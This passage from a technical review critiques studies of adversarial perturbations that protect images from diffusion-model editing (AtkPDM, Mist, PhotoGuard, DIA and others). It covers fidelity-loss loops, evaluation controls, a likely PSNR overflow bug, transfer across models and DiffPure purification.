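The penalty in the appendix is equivalent to max(δ − L_fidelity, 0). Minimising it would push an image within the budget towards the limit and have no effect on an image outside it. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the gradient that Shih and colleagues give a few lines later applies only outside the budget and lowers the fidelity loss, as do both versions of the algorithm.

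It is harder to tell whether the experiments cut out the main object after the optimisation. The early draft describes this step and the later version omits it, but both report identical scores for the three pixel-space models. Either the experiments never included the step, or they did and the later description is incomplete. The code that produced the scores would settle this, and the slides by Shih and colleagues list a code release. Until that code is checked, a replication should report results for the whole image and treat masking as a separate experiment.

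Neither version of the algorithm limits pixel values to the valid range or rounds them to whole levels. Saving an ordinary image file requires both, so the owner should recompute the fidelity loss on the saved file. An encoder of this type outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code. Starting from the mean gives the same result each time, while starting from a random sample adds a small change unrelated to the attack.

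### When the loop goes wrong

A fidelity stage can run forever if its budget, δ, is below the lowest fidelity loss it can reach. In AtkPDM+, even the best latent code may not reproduce the original exactly, so this minimum can be above zero. To avoid an endless loop, the owner should encode and decode the original before attacking, measure the fidelity loss of the result, and set δ comfortably above it.

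Steps that are too long can also keep the stage from ending. The fidelity loss adds up distances, not squared distances, so its slope need not shrink as the image approaches the original. Suppose the budget lets a value differ from the original by up to 0.1, the current difference is 0.3, and each fidelity step changes it by 0.5. The difference then alternates between 0.3 and −0.2 indefinitely. Halving the step whenever the fidelity loss fails to fall solves this.

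The algorithm on the poster by Shih and colleagues takes at most one fidelity step per round, and only when the image is over budget. That version can't get stuck in the fidelity stage, but it may return an image that is still over budget, especially after an attack step of 100/255. A safer compromise is to cap the number of fidelity steps and keep a copy of the best image that met the budget.

Numerical errors can instead end the stage too early. If the matrix square root in the 2-Wasserstein distance produces an undefined value, most programming languages treat "greater than δ" as false. The stage then ends as though the image were within budget, and every later result is meaningless. The program should check for undefined values after each step.

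A fidelity stage that undoes the attack is hard to notice because the loop runs normally and returns a good-looking image. The raw feature loss is a poor guide, since it changes with every new timestep and noise sample. Progress can be tracked more reliably by measuring the loss on a fixed set of timesteps and noise samples before the attack step, after it, and after the fidelity stage. If the loss rises and then returns to its old value in every round, the attack is making no progress. Measuring the loss between two noisy copies of the unaltered original gives the level that noise alone produces.

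The fidelity loss at the end of each round helps to find the cause. If it is far below δ, the fidelity steps are too long and are removing more of the change than the budget requires. If it is close to δ and the feature loss still doesn't improve, the budget may be too tight, or the attack step may be so large that its gradient is no longer reliable. It is better to try reducing γ_attack before raising δ, because this keeps the same limit on visible changes to the image.

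## Judging whether an attack worked

The only direct way to judge an attack is to run the editor's model on the altered images and compare the results with ordinary edits. Shih and colleagues did this for the three DDPM models of churches, cats and faces. AtkPDM clearly scored better than the older losses. It's harder to tell how much protection it gives, because the experiment lacks some basic controls and one of its measures is probably miscalculated.

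### The main experiment

Shih and colleagues attacked 30 images for each model. Half came from the model's training data and half from a keyword search of the web. They then ran SDEdit from timestep 500, which they considered a good balance between faithfulness to the original and freedom to edit.

Both baselines use the semantic loss, computed on noisy pixels. One raises it, as AdvDM does. The other lowers it, because Xue and colleagues had found that this could work better on latent models. The table gives averages, leaving out PSNR for reasons explained below:

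| Images | Attack | Altered image: SSIM | LPIPS | Edit: SSIM | LPIPS | IA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | Raise semantic loss | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Churches | Lower semantic loss | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Churches | AtkPDM | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Churches | AtkPDM+ | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Cats | Raise semantic loss | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
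| Cats | Lower semantic loss | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Cats | AtkPDM | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Cats | AtkPDM+ | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Faces | Raise semantic loss | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Faces | Lower semantic loss | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Faces | AtkPDM | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Faces | AtkPDM+ | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

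Plain AtkPDM beat both baselines on every score in the table. Its altered images were closer to the originals, and editing them gave results further from the edits of the clean images. The gap was widest on faces, where the edit LPIPS was 0.40 for AtkPDM, 0.24 for AtkPDM+ and 0.08 for the better baseline.

On cats, AtkPDM+ and the better baseline changed the edits by about the same amount. Both had an LPIPS of 0.18, while the baseline did slightly better on SSIM and AtkPDM+ did slightly better on the IA-Score. But AtkPDM+ distorted the attacked images much less, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.80 for the baseline. Owners are unlikely to want to publish images as distorted as the baseline's.

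Chance can't explain the large gaps. On faces, the edit LPIPS varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.05 for AtkPDM and 0.04 for the better baseline. Dividing by the square root of 30, the number of images, gives an uncertainty of about 0.01 in each average. Gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 are much less certain. Shih and colleagues did not run significance tests.

They also combine the training images with the web images in a single average. An owner's photograph will rarely be in the model's training data, so separate scores for the 15 web images would be more relevant to protection.

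### Comparing attacks at equal visibility

A score for the edit means little without a score for how much the attack changed the photograph, because replacing the photograph with a grey square would also ruin the edit.

Two attacks are easy to compare when one is both less visible and more disruptive to the edits. If the baselines were made as inconspicuous as AtkPDM, they would have to change the image less and would presumably disrupt the edits even less. The same reasoning favours AtkPDM+ on cats, where it disrupted the edits as much as the better baseline did, with a far less visible change to the image.

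A test on DeepFloyd IF is harder to interpret. Shih and colleagues report that the older attack, which lowers the semantic loss, had an edit LPIPS of 0.36, and its altered images had an LPIPS of 0.46. For AtkPDM+, the values were 0.10 and 0.06. The older attack changed the edit more, but it also changed the image much more, so these numbers don't show which attack is better.

Dividing one score by the other is an unreliable way to compare the attacks, though it would favour AtkPDM+ by 1.7 to 0.8. Doubling the LPIPS does not make a change twice as visible, and an attack that did almost nothing could have an excellent ratio. It would be better to run each attack with several budgets and compare the edits where the altered images have the same LPIPS, say 0.1, but the published results have only one setting per attack and model.

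The alteration can also raise the edit score without disrupting the model. If the denoiser copied the alteration into its output, the two edits would differ about as much as the two inputs do. On faces, AtkPDM's inputs differed by an LPIPS of 0.36 and its edits by 0.40, so LPIPS alone can't rule this out. The low IA-Score of 0.62 suggests a larger change in content, but the altered images have no IA-Score to compare it with.

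AtkPDM+ gives better evidence of real disruption. On all three models, it changed the edits two to two and a half times as much as the inputs (0.33 against 0.13 on churches, for example). The baselines changed the inputs more than the edits. On faces, the baseline that lowers the semantic loss changed the input by 0.91 and the edit by 0.08, so the denoiser removed nearly all of a very conspicuous perturbation.

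A useful control would be random noise, or a random change to the latent code, scaled so that the altered image has the same LPIPS distance from the original as it does under the attack. Any extra effect the attack has on the edit would then come from the choice of perturbation rather than its size.

### How much edits differ without an attack

Because Shih and colleagues used the same random seed for both edits, an unaltered image would give two identical edits, with an LPIPS of 0 and an IA-Score of 1. Any difference from those values comes from the alteration.

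If the clean and attacked images are edited with the same seed, an attack that has no effect gives a difference of zero, but this doesn't show what counts as a large difference. When editing starts from timestep 500, the model has to invent much of the picture, so two edits of the same clean image of a church with different seeds can have different windows, stonework and clouds, and the person editing it might be happy with either.

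If changing only the seed altered such edits by an average LPIPS of 0.40, AtkPDM's score of 0.40 would mean that the attack changes an edit about as much as a new seed would. If the average were 0.15, the same score would be much stronger evidence that the attack worked. Shih and colleagues do not report this average, although it can be measured without running an attack.

With s and s′ as two seeds, a fuller test would measure three distances for each image:

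attack only: d(SDEdit(x, s), SDEdit(x′, s))

seed only: d(SDEdit(x, s), SDEdit(x, s′))

attack and seed: d(SDEdit(x, s), SDEdit(x′, s′))

All three distances use the same timestep. The published scores correspond to the first distance. Comparing the third distance with the second is closer to the editor's situation, because the editor has no clean edit with a matching seed. If the third is no larger than the second, edits of the altered image differ from clean edits no more than clean edits differ from each other.

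Using several seeds also matters because the editor can try again. Tang and colleagues used five seeds in their study of latent models. If an attack ruins 80% of edits and the attempts are independent, an editor who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one usable picture. The share of images for which every attempt fails would be a more useful measure than an average distance, which doesn't show the effect of repeated attempts.

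### Whether the edit is spoiled

None of these distances measures whether an edit is spoiled, which is the problem Tang and colleagues raised with their caption tests. They found it again when they protected photographs with PhotoGuard and asked a latent model to edit them into styles such as Cubism and Surrealism. In 68% or 78% of cases, depending on the score, the edit of the protected photograph matched the requested style at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, another protection tool, the figure was 54% to 57%.

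The DDPM models take no prompt, so a researcher can't repeat this test on them directly. Human judges could say whether each edit looks like an acceptable photograph, without knowing which edits came from altered images. For faces, a recognition network could check whether the edit still shows the same person.

The right test depends on what the image's owner wants to prevent. If an edit produces a convincing picture of a stranger, the attack has worked for someone who wants to keep their face out of a fake, but not for a photographer who wants to stop people from making attractive variations of a picture.

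When Shih and colleagues attacked latent models with AtkPDM, AtkPDM+ and three older methods, the edits had an LPIPS of 0.63 to 0.81 and an IA-Score of 0.44 to 0.54. On the pixel-space models, plain AtkPDM reached an LPIPS of about 0.40 and an IA-Score of 0.62 to 0.81. AtkPDM's effect seems considerably milder on pixel-space models, though the comparison is rough because the editing set-ups differ. Its altered images also look worse when it attacks pixel-space models, which Shih and colleagues list as a limitation.

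### The problem with PSNR

The PSNR scores barely distinguish between a faint alteration and a completely different picture:

| Images compared | SSIM | LPIPS | Reported PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits of faces, pixel-space model, semantic loss raised | 0.99 | 0.02 | 37.96 |
| Original and altered faces, AtkPDM+ | 0.81 | 0.12 | 28.39 |
| Original and altered faces, semantic loss lowered | 0.25 | 0.91 | 28.09 |
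| Edits of faces, latent model, Mist | 0.19 | 0.81 | 27.99 |
| Edits of churches, latent model, Mist | 0.14 | 0.76 | 27.95 |

The PSNR is high for nearly identical images, as it should be, but it levels off near 28 decibels as the images become more different. None of the averages for the pixel-space or latent models is below 27.95. A correctly computed PSNR has no such floor. For two images with independent pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 255, the PSNR would be about 7.8 decibels.

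The reported PSNR also conflicts with the SSIM. For the faces altered by lowering the semantic loss, 28.09 decibels means an average squared error of 101. The part of SSIM that compares contrast and structure in each small window can be written as:

1 − v / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C)

Here v is the variance of the difference between the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the windows themselves, and C is a constant, normally 58.5 for 8-bit images. Adding grain with a variance of 101 to a perfectly flat picture gives a score of 1 − 101 / (0 + 101 + 58.5), or 0.37. A textured picture would score higher with the same grain, because its own variance makes the denominator larger.

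But the reported average SSIM is 0.25. With the usual SSIM settings, an error of that size could produce this score only if the perturbation systematically reversed fine contrast. It is much more likely that the true error was larger and the PSNR is wrong.

The 8-bit wrap-around suggested earlier would explain the floor. When a result exceeds 255, the program keeps only its remainder after division by 256. For example, if two pixels have the values 200 and 30, their difference is 170, and its square is 28,900. Since 28,900 = 112 × 256 + 228, the program stores 228.

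When a program squares pixel differences using unsigned 8-bit integers, which can't exceed 255, differences below 16 are safe because 15² is 225. A difference of 16 gives 256, which wraps around to 0, so the program treats the two pixels as identical. The calculation can therefore look normal for similar images and fail for different ones.

For unrelated pictures, assume that all 256 possible remainders of the difference are equally common. The stored squares then average out as follows:

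| Remainder of the difference | Share of pixels | Average stored square |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1/2 | 125 |
| 2 × an odd number | 1/4 | 116 |
| 4 × an odd number | 1/8 | 80 |
| 8 × an odd number | 1/16 | 64 |
| Multiple of 16 | 1/16 | 0 |

The weighted average is 62.5 + 29 + 10 + 4 + 0 = 105.5, which gives:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 105.5) = 27.9 decibels

That is almost exactly the reported floor. Real pictures don't have perfectly even differences, so small departures from 27.9 are expected. In Python, subtracting two 8-bit NumPy arrays, squaring the result and taking the mean produces this error without warning.

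Widely used code avoids the problem. ModelScope's *image portrait enhancement metric* converts both images to 64-bit floating-point numbers before subtracting them. Part of that file comes from BasicSR, an open-source toolbox for image restoration. BasicSR also has a version of PSNR that takes 1 instead of 255 as the largest pixel value. Using one of these routines correctly would not produce the floor, but a short calculation written from scratch easily could.

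Shih and colleagues do not name the routine they used, so wrap-around is only an inference until someone checks the evaluation code. Recalculating the PSNR from the saved images would be a quick way to test it. Until then, the PSNR columns are best ignored. Wrap-around would not affect SSIM, LPIPS or the IA-Score, which use different calculations.

A correct PSNR would also help show how large the baseline perturbations were. An attack that stays within ±16/255 can't have a PSNR below 24 decibels. Shih and colleagues do not give a per-pixel budget for the baselines, so it is unclear whether these attacks stayed within the limits Xue and Chen used.

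### JPEG compression and cropping

Websites often compress uploaded pictures, and an editor may crop a photograph before using it. Either could weaken a carefully chosen perturbation. Shih and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 25, which is strong enough to damage a picture visibly, and a 20% crop followed by enlargement to the original size. The scores without processing match those for AtkPDM+ on churches:

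| Processing before the edit | SSIM | LPIPS | IA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Crop 20% and resize | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

All the scores moved in the direction of a stronger attack. Shih and colleagues concluded that both kinds of processing make AtkPDM+ more effective rather than defending against it.

But cropping alone changes the edit. If "20%" means that the crop keeps the middle 80% of the width and height, enlarging it to 256 × 256 magnifies everything by a factor of 1.25. Details near the edge move by up to 26 pixels along each axis, and the average shift is about 13 pixels. SSIM compares small windows at the same position in both images, so it would fall even with a clean input and a perfect edit.

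The random noise adds to the difference. With the same seed, the noise pattern stays fixed while the picture underneath it moves, so the denoiser receives a different combination of picture and noise at every point and may generate different details.

JPEG compression at quality 25 removes fine texture and can leave visible 8 × 8 blocks, but it keeps the image content in place. It changed the scores much less than cropping did. The rise in LPIPS from 0.33 to 0.36 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.07 between images, and compression could cause it even if it removed part of the perturbation.

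The missing control is a clean image that goes through the same processing. With one seed for all four edits, the design would be:

| | Clean image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| No processing | Edit A | Edit B |
| Cropped or compressed | Edit C | Edit D |

The distance between A and B measures the strength of the original attack, the distance between C and D measures how much of it survives the processing, and the distance between A and C measures the effect of the processing alone. If the published scores compare A with D, they combine the effects of the attack and the processing. For example, a crop could remove almost all of the protection, leaving C and D nearly identical, and still produce an LPIPS of 0.42 between A and D.

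The comparison has to be between C and D. Subtracting the distance between A and C from the distance between A and D would not give the same result, because distances between images don't simply add up. Shih and colleagues report no scores for cropped or compressed clean images, so their results do not show that AtkPDM+ survives cropping or compression.

Xue and Chen ran similar tests on a latent model, with attacks at a budget of 16/255. They used the FID, which does not require the images to be aligned. For AdvDM, cropping lowered the FID of the edits from 297 to 210, compared with 166 for unprotected images, while JPEG compression at the milder quality of 65 lowered it only to 296. Cropping also weakened PhotoGuard, lowering the FID from 375 to 295, while compression lowered it only to 359.

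When the attack lowered AdvDM's loss instead of raising it, cropping increased the FID from 221 to 271. The crop may have strengthened the attack, or it may have made the edits less like the reference images for reasons unrelated to the attack. The unprotected images in this test were not cropped, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether pixel space is a barrier

The titles of the two main studies, *Pixel is a Barrier* and *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, contradict each other, but their experiments do not. They tested different attacks under different conditions:

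| | Xue and Chen | Shih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Semantic loss | Distance between middle-block features |
| Limit on the change | 4, 8 or 16/255 per pixel | Fidelity loss, with an unstated budget |
| Search | Over pixels | Over pixels or latent codes |
| Pixel-space models | Guided Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF | DDPM models of churches, cats and faces, DeepFloyd IF |
| Edit compared with | The original image | The clean edit with the same seed |

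Xue and Chen found that attacks developed for latent models had little effect on pixel-space models within a strict per-pixel budget. The baselines in the other study support this, since raising or lowering the semantic loss left edits of faces almost unchanged even with very conspicuous perturbations. AtkPDM's success on the same models does not contradict the finding, because the attack uses a different loss and a different limit.

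AtkPDM contradicts the conclusion that pixel-space diffusion models are robust to adversarial attacks in general. Xue and Chen had good evidence about the attacks they tried, but those attacks' failure could not show that every other attack would fail.

The different reference images also make the scores hard to compare. For the second stage of DeepFloyd IF, Xue and Chen report an LPIPS of 0.15 between the original images and their edits, rising to 0.21 after an attack at 16/255. LPIPS is a sum of squared differences, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. If the scores were for a single image, the LPIPS between the clean and attacked edits could be anywhere from (√0.21 − √0.15)² to (√0.21 + √0.15)², or about 0.005 to 0.71, so the two edits could be nearly identical or very different.

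Scores that compare edits with the original can therefore miss changes that a comparison with paired seeds would detect. This may partly explain why lowering the semantic loss strongly affected DeepFloyd IF in the later study, with an edit LPIPS of 0.36. That attack also altered the images conspicuously, whereas Xue and Chen raised the loss in their main test. Their conclusion still holds for the owner's purposes, because the attacked edits remained about as natural and as close to the originals as the unattacked ones.

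It is still unclear how much of AtkPDM's success comes from its feature loss and how much from its looser limit on changes to individual pixels. The church ablation suggests that the loss matters, but Shih and colleagues do not report results for the feature loss under the tighter limit of 16/255.

Running that test on Guided Diffusion with paired seeds would connect the two studies. If the edits broke down, a better loss would be enough to overcome the robustness Xue and Chen observed. If they did not, either the tighter limit or the different model could be the cause, and repeating the test on the church model would show which.

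## Carrying an attack over to other models

An owner publishes one altered file, and anyone who downloads it can edit it with any model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that the black-box case is therefore the hard one for owners, whereas research on attacks as a threat treats full access to the model as the worst case.

Owners also can't revise the alteration after publishing the image, and rerunning the attack on each new model helps only if they know which models to cover.

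### From churches to bedrooms

Shih and colleagues tested this once. They altered pictures of churches with AtkPDM+, using the church model, and then edited the same files with Google's DDPM model of bedrooms:

| Model used for the edit | SSIM | LPIPS | IA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church model (attacked) | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Bedroom model | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

All three scores moved towards a weaker attack, but LPIPS fell by only 12%. Shih and colleagues call this successful black-box transfer.

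This is an easy case, though, because the two models come from the same developer and share a U-Net design, a training objective and a noise schedule. They differ mainly in their training images and the resulting weights. An attack on the middle block is more likely to carry over when the other network has the same middle block in the same place.

The pairing is also odd, because nobody who wants a variation of a church would choose a bedroom model. Starting from timestep 500, that model fills in the missing detail with whatever is likely in a bedroom, so even its edit of the clean picture may be useless. The LPIPS of 0.29 shows that the alteration changes the output, but there may have been no good edit for the attack to prevent. Guided Diffusion would be a better second model, because it has a different design and was trained on pictures of many subjects.

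### When the editor's model differs from the one attacked

Studies of latent models have tested transfer much more thoroughly. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, applied six protections to pictures for 2,100 inpainting tasks, in which the editor repaints part of a picture to fit a text prompt. They attacked only Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255, then edited the pictures with versions 1.5 and 2.0. The scores compare these edits with the same model's edits of the unprotected pictures:

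| Protection | LPIPS, version 1.5 | LPIPS, version 2.0 | FID, version 1.5 | FID, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.49 | 0.51 | 60 | 56 |
| Mist | 0.56 | 0.55 | 72 | 68 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.55 | 0.55 | 70 | 67 |
| Score distillation | 0.52 | 0.49 | 43 | 41 |
| DiffusionGuard (for inpainting) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 53 | 46 |
| AdvPaint (for inpainting) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 79 | 67 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that the transfer is imperfect, but the protections kept most of their effect. LPIPS fell by at most 9%, and FID by 3% to 14%. This is probably because version 2.0 has a new denoiser but an autoencoder of the same design, and these attacks do most of their damage in the encoder. Different pixel-space models do not share a component like this.

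The same protections failed on five newer editors: Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. For example, when asked to move a kitten indoors and sit it on a table, all five edited the protected picture about as well as the unprotected one. Zhao and colleagues give examples but no scores for these editors, so the failure rate over many pictures is unknown.

At least one of these editors is vulnerable to a direct attack. Zhao and colleagues reran PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist on Step1X-Edit itself, a latent model with a transformer denoiser. Edits of the protected pictures then differed from ordinary edits by an LPIPS of 0.34 to 0.42, so the mismatch caused the earlier failure on this model. However, the edits still followed the prompt, with CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches a text, of 20.6 to 21.3, compared with 20.35 for unprotected pictures. As in the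 tests by Tang and colleagues, a protection can change an edit a great deal without making it useless.

Comparing raw scores across models can also mislead, because some models change even unprotected pictures more than others do. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to learn a single protective pattern that an owner can add to any picture. The edits had an LPIPS of 0.61 on version 1.5 and 0.66 on version 2.0, but the higher score is not enough to show that the attack worked better on version 2.0. The CLIP similarity between an unprotected picture and its edit was 0.74 for version 1.5 and 0.69 for version 2.0, and the pattern lowered it by similar amounts, 0.07 and 0.08.

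One possible remedy is to attack several models at once. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) suggests this for a network that produces protective perturbations in one pass, which would need the extra computation only during training. Whether such protection would work on newer models is still unknown.

### When only the editing method changes

SDEdit is one of several ways to edit a picture with a diffusion model. Another is deterministic inversion, usually called DDIM inversion, which adds the noise the denoiser predicts where SDEdit adds random noise. For a pixel-space model, each step is:

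x_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} · x̂ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

Here x̂ is the clean image implied by the current prediction. After many steps, the picture becomes a noise-like code from which the model can approximately rebuild it. The editor then changes the prompt and runs the model back from that code.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, attack this procedure in latent models. One version, DIA-R, inverts the altered image, rebuilds it, and makes the result as different as possible from the input:

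maximise over x′: ‖rebuild(invert(x′)) − x′‖²

The gradient has to pass through every step in both directions. Hong and colleagues use ten steps each way and compute the gradient one step at a time, so the attack needs only 6 to 7 gigabytes of memory.

They protected 700 pictures and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the edit and its prompt for six of them, where a lower score means a stronger attack:

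| Inversion | Editing | No attack | AdvDM | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | DDIM | 25.7 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| DDIM | MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.3 | 19.3 |
| Null-text | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.6 | 23.7 | 22.3 |
| Negative-prompt | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| DDIM | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| Direct | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

On the same model, the effect of DIA-R on the score ranged from a drop of 10.4 points to a slight rise. Changing the model made less difference. With plain DDIM inversion and editing, DIA-R lowered the score by 2.2 points on version 1.4, 1.6 on version 2.0 and 2.1 on version 2.1.

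Two combinations resisted the attack, with different consequences for an image's owner. DDIM inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the model's attention maps, often loses the original content even without an attack, so there is less to protect. Direct inversion corrects the path back to the image as it goes, and its edits of protected pictures look much like its edits of unprotected ones.

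Even the number of steps the editor uses matters. DIA-PT, the other version of the attack, lowered the score by 4.9 points with 20 steps, 2.5 with 50 and 1.5 with 1000.

AtkPDM's published tests on pixel-space models all use SDEdit, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack works against editing by inversion. Inversion could make a pixel-space model easier to attack, because it adds no random noise to mask the perturbation or disturb the attack's gradient. DIA-R's loss does not need an encoder, but Hong and colleagues tested it only on latent models, where the encoder may account for some of the effect.

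### Rerunning AtkPDM on a latent model

AtkPDM's feature loss needs a U-Net, which many latent models also have. Shih and colleagues reran the attack on latent diffusion, following the evaluation settings of Xue and colleagues, whose score distillation attack they call Diff-Protect. Each cell gives the LPIPS of the altered image, then that of the edit:

| Attack | Churches | Cats | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
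| AdvDM | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.74 |
| Mist | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.27 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.81 |
| Diff-Protect (loss lowered) | 0.24 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.72 | 0.33 / 0.76 |
| AtkPDM | 0.24 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.78 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.20 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.63 |

Plain AtkPDM roughly matches the older attacks, and its alterations are about as visible. Shih and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in U-Net diffusion models. The encoder could explain the result equally well, because anything that moves the latent code far enough will also move the middle block's features. Attacking the latent code directly, as Xue and colleagues did with the semantic loss, would distinguish the two explanations.

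These edit scores are far above the 0.40 or so that plain AtkPDM reached on pixel-space models. A larger perturbation can't explain the gap, because plain AtkPDM's alterations were slightly more visible on those models. The different editing settings may play a part, and so may the choice of models, since each DDPM model has learned only one kind of picture. A church model tends to produce a church whatever its input, which may limit how different two edits with the same seed can be. Editing pairs of unrelated church photographs with one seed would measure that limit.

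Shih and colleagues do not report whether an image altered to disrupt a pixel-space model also disrupts a latent diffusion model. An image owner who wanted to protect against both could add the two losses together, but a single perturbation budget would then have to cover both attacks.

### Cascaded models with text prompts

DeepFloyd IF complicates the attack because it works in stages. Xue and Chen describe how to run SDEdit with the model's second stage. The editor shrinks the photograph to 256 × 256 and to 64 × 64, adds noise to the larger copy, and denoises it, guided by the small copy and a text prompt. The third stage can then enlarge the result to 1024 × 1024.

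The altered photograph thus enters the model twice, and the small copy has no added noise. If the attack changes only the larger copy, as in Xue and Chen's test, the small one still supplies the correct layout and colours. A real editor would have to make both copies from the altered file.

Shrinking an image also weakens fine-grained perturbations. Reducing it from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 by simple averaging replaces each block of 64 pixels with its mean. If the attack raises or lowers each pixel by 16 levels at random, the typical change in the smaller image is 16/√64, or 2 levels. Broad changes in shading survive much better, which should favour a search through an autoencoder.

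Each stage has its own U-Net, so an owner could add up the feature losses for the first two stages and include the shrinking step in the gradient. The prompt is harder to handle because it affects the features and the owner doesn't know it in advance. An empty prompt may be enough, since *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) used one in a successful attack on latent editors.

### Pixel-space transformers

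A pixel-space transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes several designs. JiT is a plain transformer that works on large patches and predicts the clean image. PixelDiT adds a second pathway for fine detail. PixelDiT2 has a single pathway that also receives features from a pretrained vision encoder. *DuSPiT* (2026) runs a detail branch alongside the main one.

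Nobody appears to have published an adversarial robustness test of any of these four models. Most of AtkPDM would carry over to them, but its main target would not:

| Part of AtkPDM | Counterpart in a pixel-space transformer |
|---|---|
| Fidelity loss and autoencoder | The same, because neither involves the editor's model |
| Noisy copies at random timesteps | The same, using the new model's noise formula |
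| Middle-block features | No exact counterpart; tokens from a block partway through |
| 2-Wasserstein distance | The same, with each token as one sample |

PixelDiT has the closest thing to a middle block. According to *MOSAIK* (2026), it divides a 1024 × 1024 image into patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 4,096 tokens. The patch-level pathway determines the overall content and passes its output to the pixel-level pathway. An attack could target that output, but the pixel-level pathway also receives the pixels themselves, much as skip connections carry detail past a U-Net's middle block.

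A plain transformer like JiT has no such junction, so the attacker would have to find a good block by experiment. Changing the features may not be enough, because later denoising can weaken the changes an attack makes to a model's internal quantities, according to *SPIN* (2026).

Predicting the clean image instead of the noise makes little difference to the older semantic loss. With the forward formula used so far, the two errors are proportional:

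‖ε̂ − ε‖² = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖x̂ − x′‖²

Here ε̂ and x̂ are the predicted noise and the predicted clean image. At any one timestep, the error in either one gives the same signed PGD step, so the loss can still be high even when the edit is perfect.

The vision encoder in PixelDiT2 might give attackers a new target. If an editing method feeds the altered photograph to that encoder, a small change to the pixels could cause a large change in the features that guide the denoiser. This would reintroduce a weakness similar to that of latent models.

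VETO shows that attacks on a transformer's internals can work. It targets FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, which process tokens from the source photograph alongside tokens for the new picture. The attack spreads the attention between the two groups so widely that the model can't pick out details of the source. On FLUX.2, a perturbation budget of 4/255 cut the success rate of edits within the original scene from 79% to under 1%, with a Gemini model judging success. The protection also worked on fine-tuned and distilled variants of the attacked editor.

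That is only indirect evidence about pixel-space transformers, because the gradient in VETO passes through an image encoder. SDEdit also has no separate source tokens, so VETO's loss would need changes. A direct test is already possible with public pretrained JiT models, which *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) used in its ImageNet experiments. Running AtkPDM and the semantic loss on JiT and Guided Diffusion, with the same ImageNet photographs, would show whether the architecture matters.

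## Attacks when the image is cleaned by a pixel-space model first

An editor can use a pixel-space model to remove the perturbation from a protected picture, then edit the cleaned picture with any latent model. This cleaning step is called purification. The pixel-space model doesn't need to be good at editing, as long as it removes the perturbation and keeps the rest of the picture. Owners therefore have a reason to attack pixel-space models, even though most people edit pictures with latent models and attacks on those work well.

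Because pixel-space models are robust, they also undermine protection against latent models. To stop an editor who purifies the image first, the owner needs a perturbation that either survives the pixel-space model or spoils its output.

### DiffPure and the choice of timestep

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure to protect image classifiers. DiffPure runs SDEdit on the incoming image with a pretrained diffusion model and a small timestep, then passes the result to the classifier. The defender doesn't need to know the attack or retrain the classifier. Under attack, classifiers using DiffPure were more accurate than the best classifiers trained to resist attacks, by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and up to 7.7 on ImageNet.

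*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that choosing the timestep involves a compromise, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the picture.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first is that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and altered images never increases as the forward process adds noise. The theorem doesn't establish how much the divergence decreases. For a change of 4/255 to every value of a 256 × 256 image, the formula used earlier still gives a divergence of about 360 nats at timestep 150, DiffPure's default for ImageNet, so the denoiser, rather than the added noise, has to remove the perturbation.

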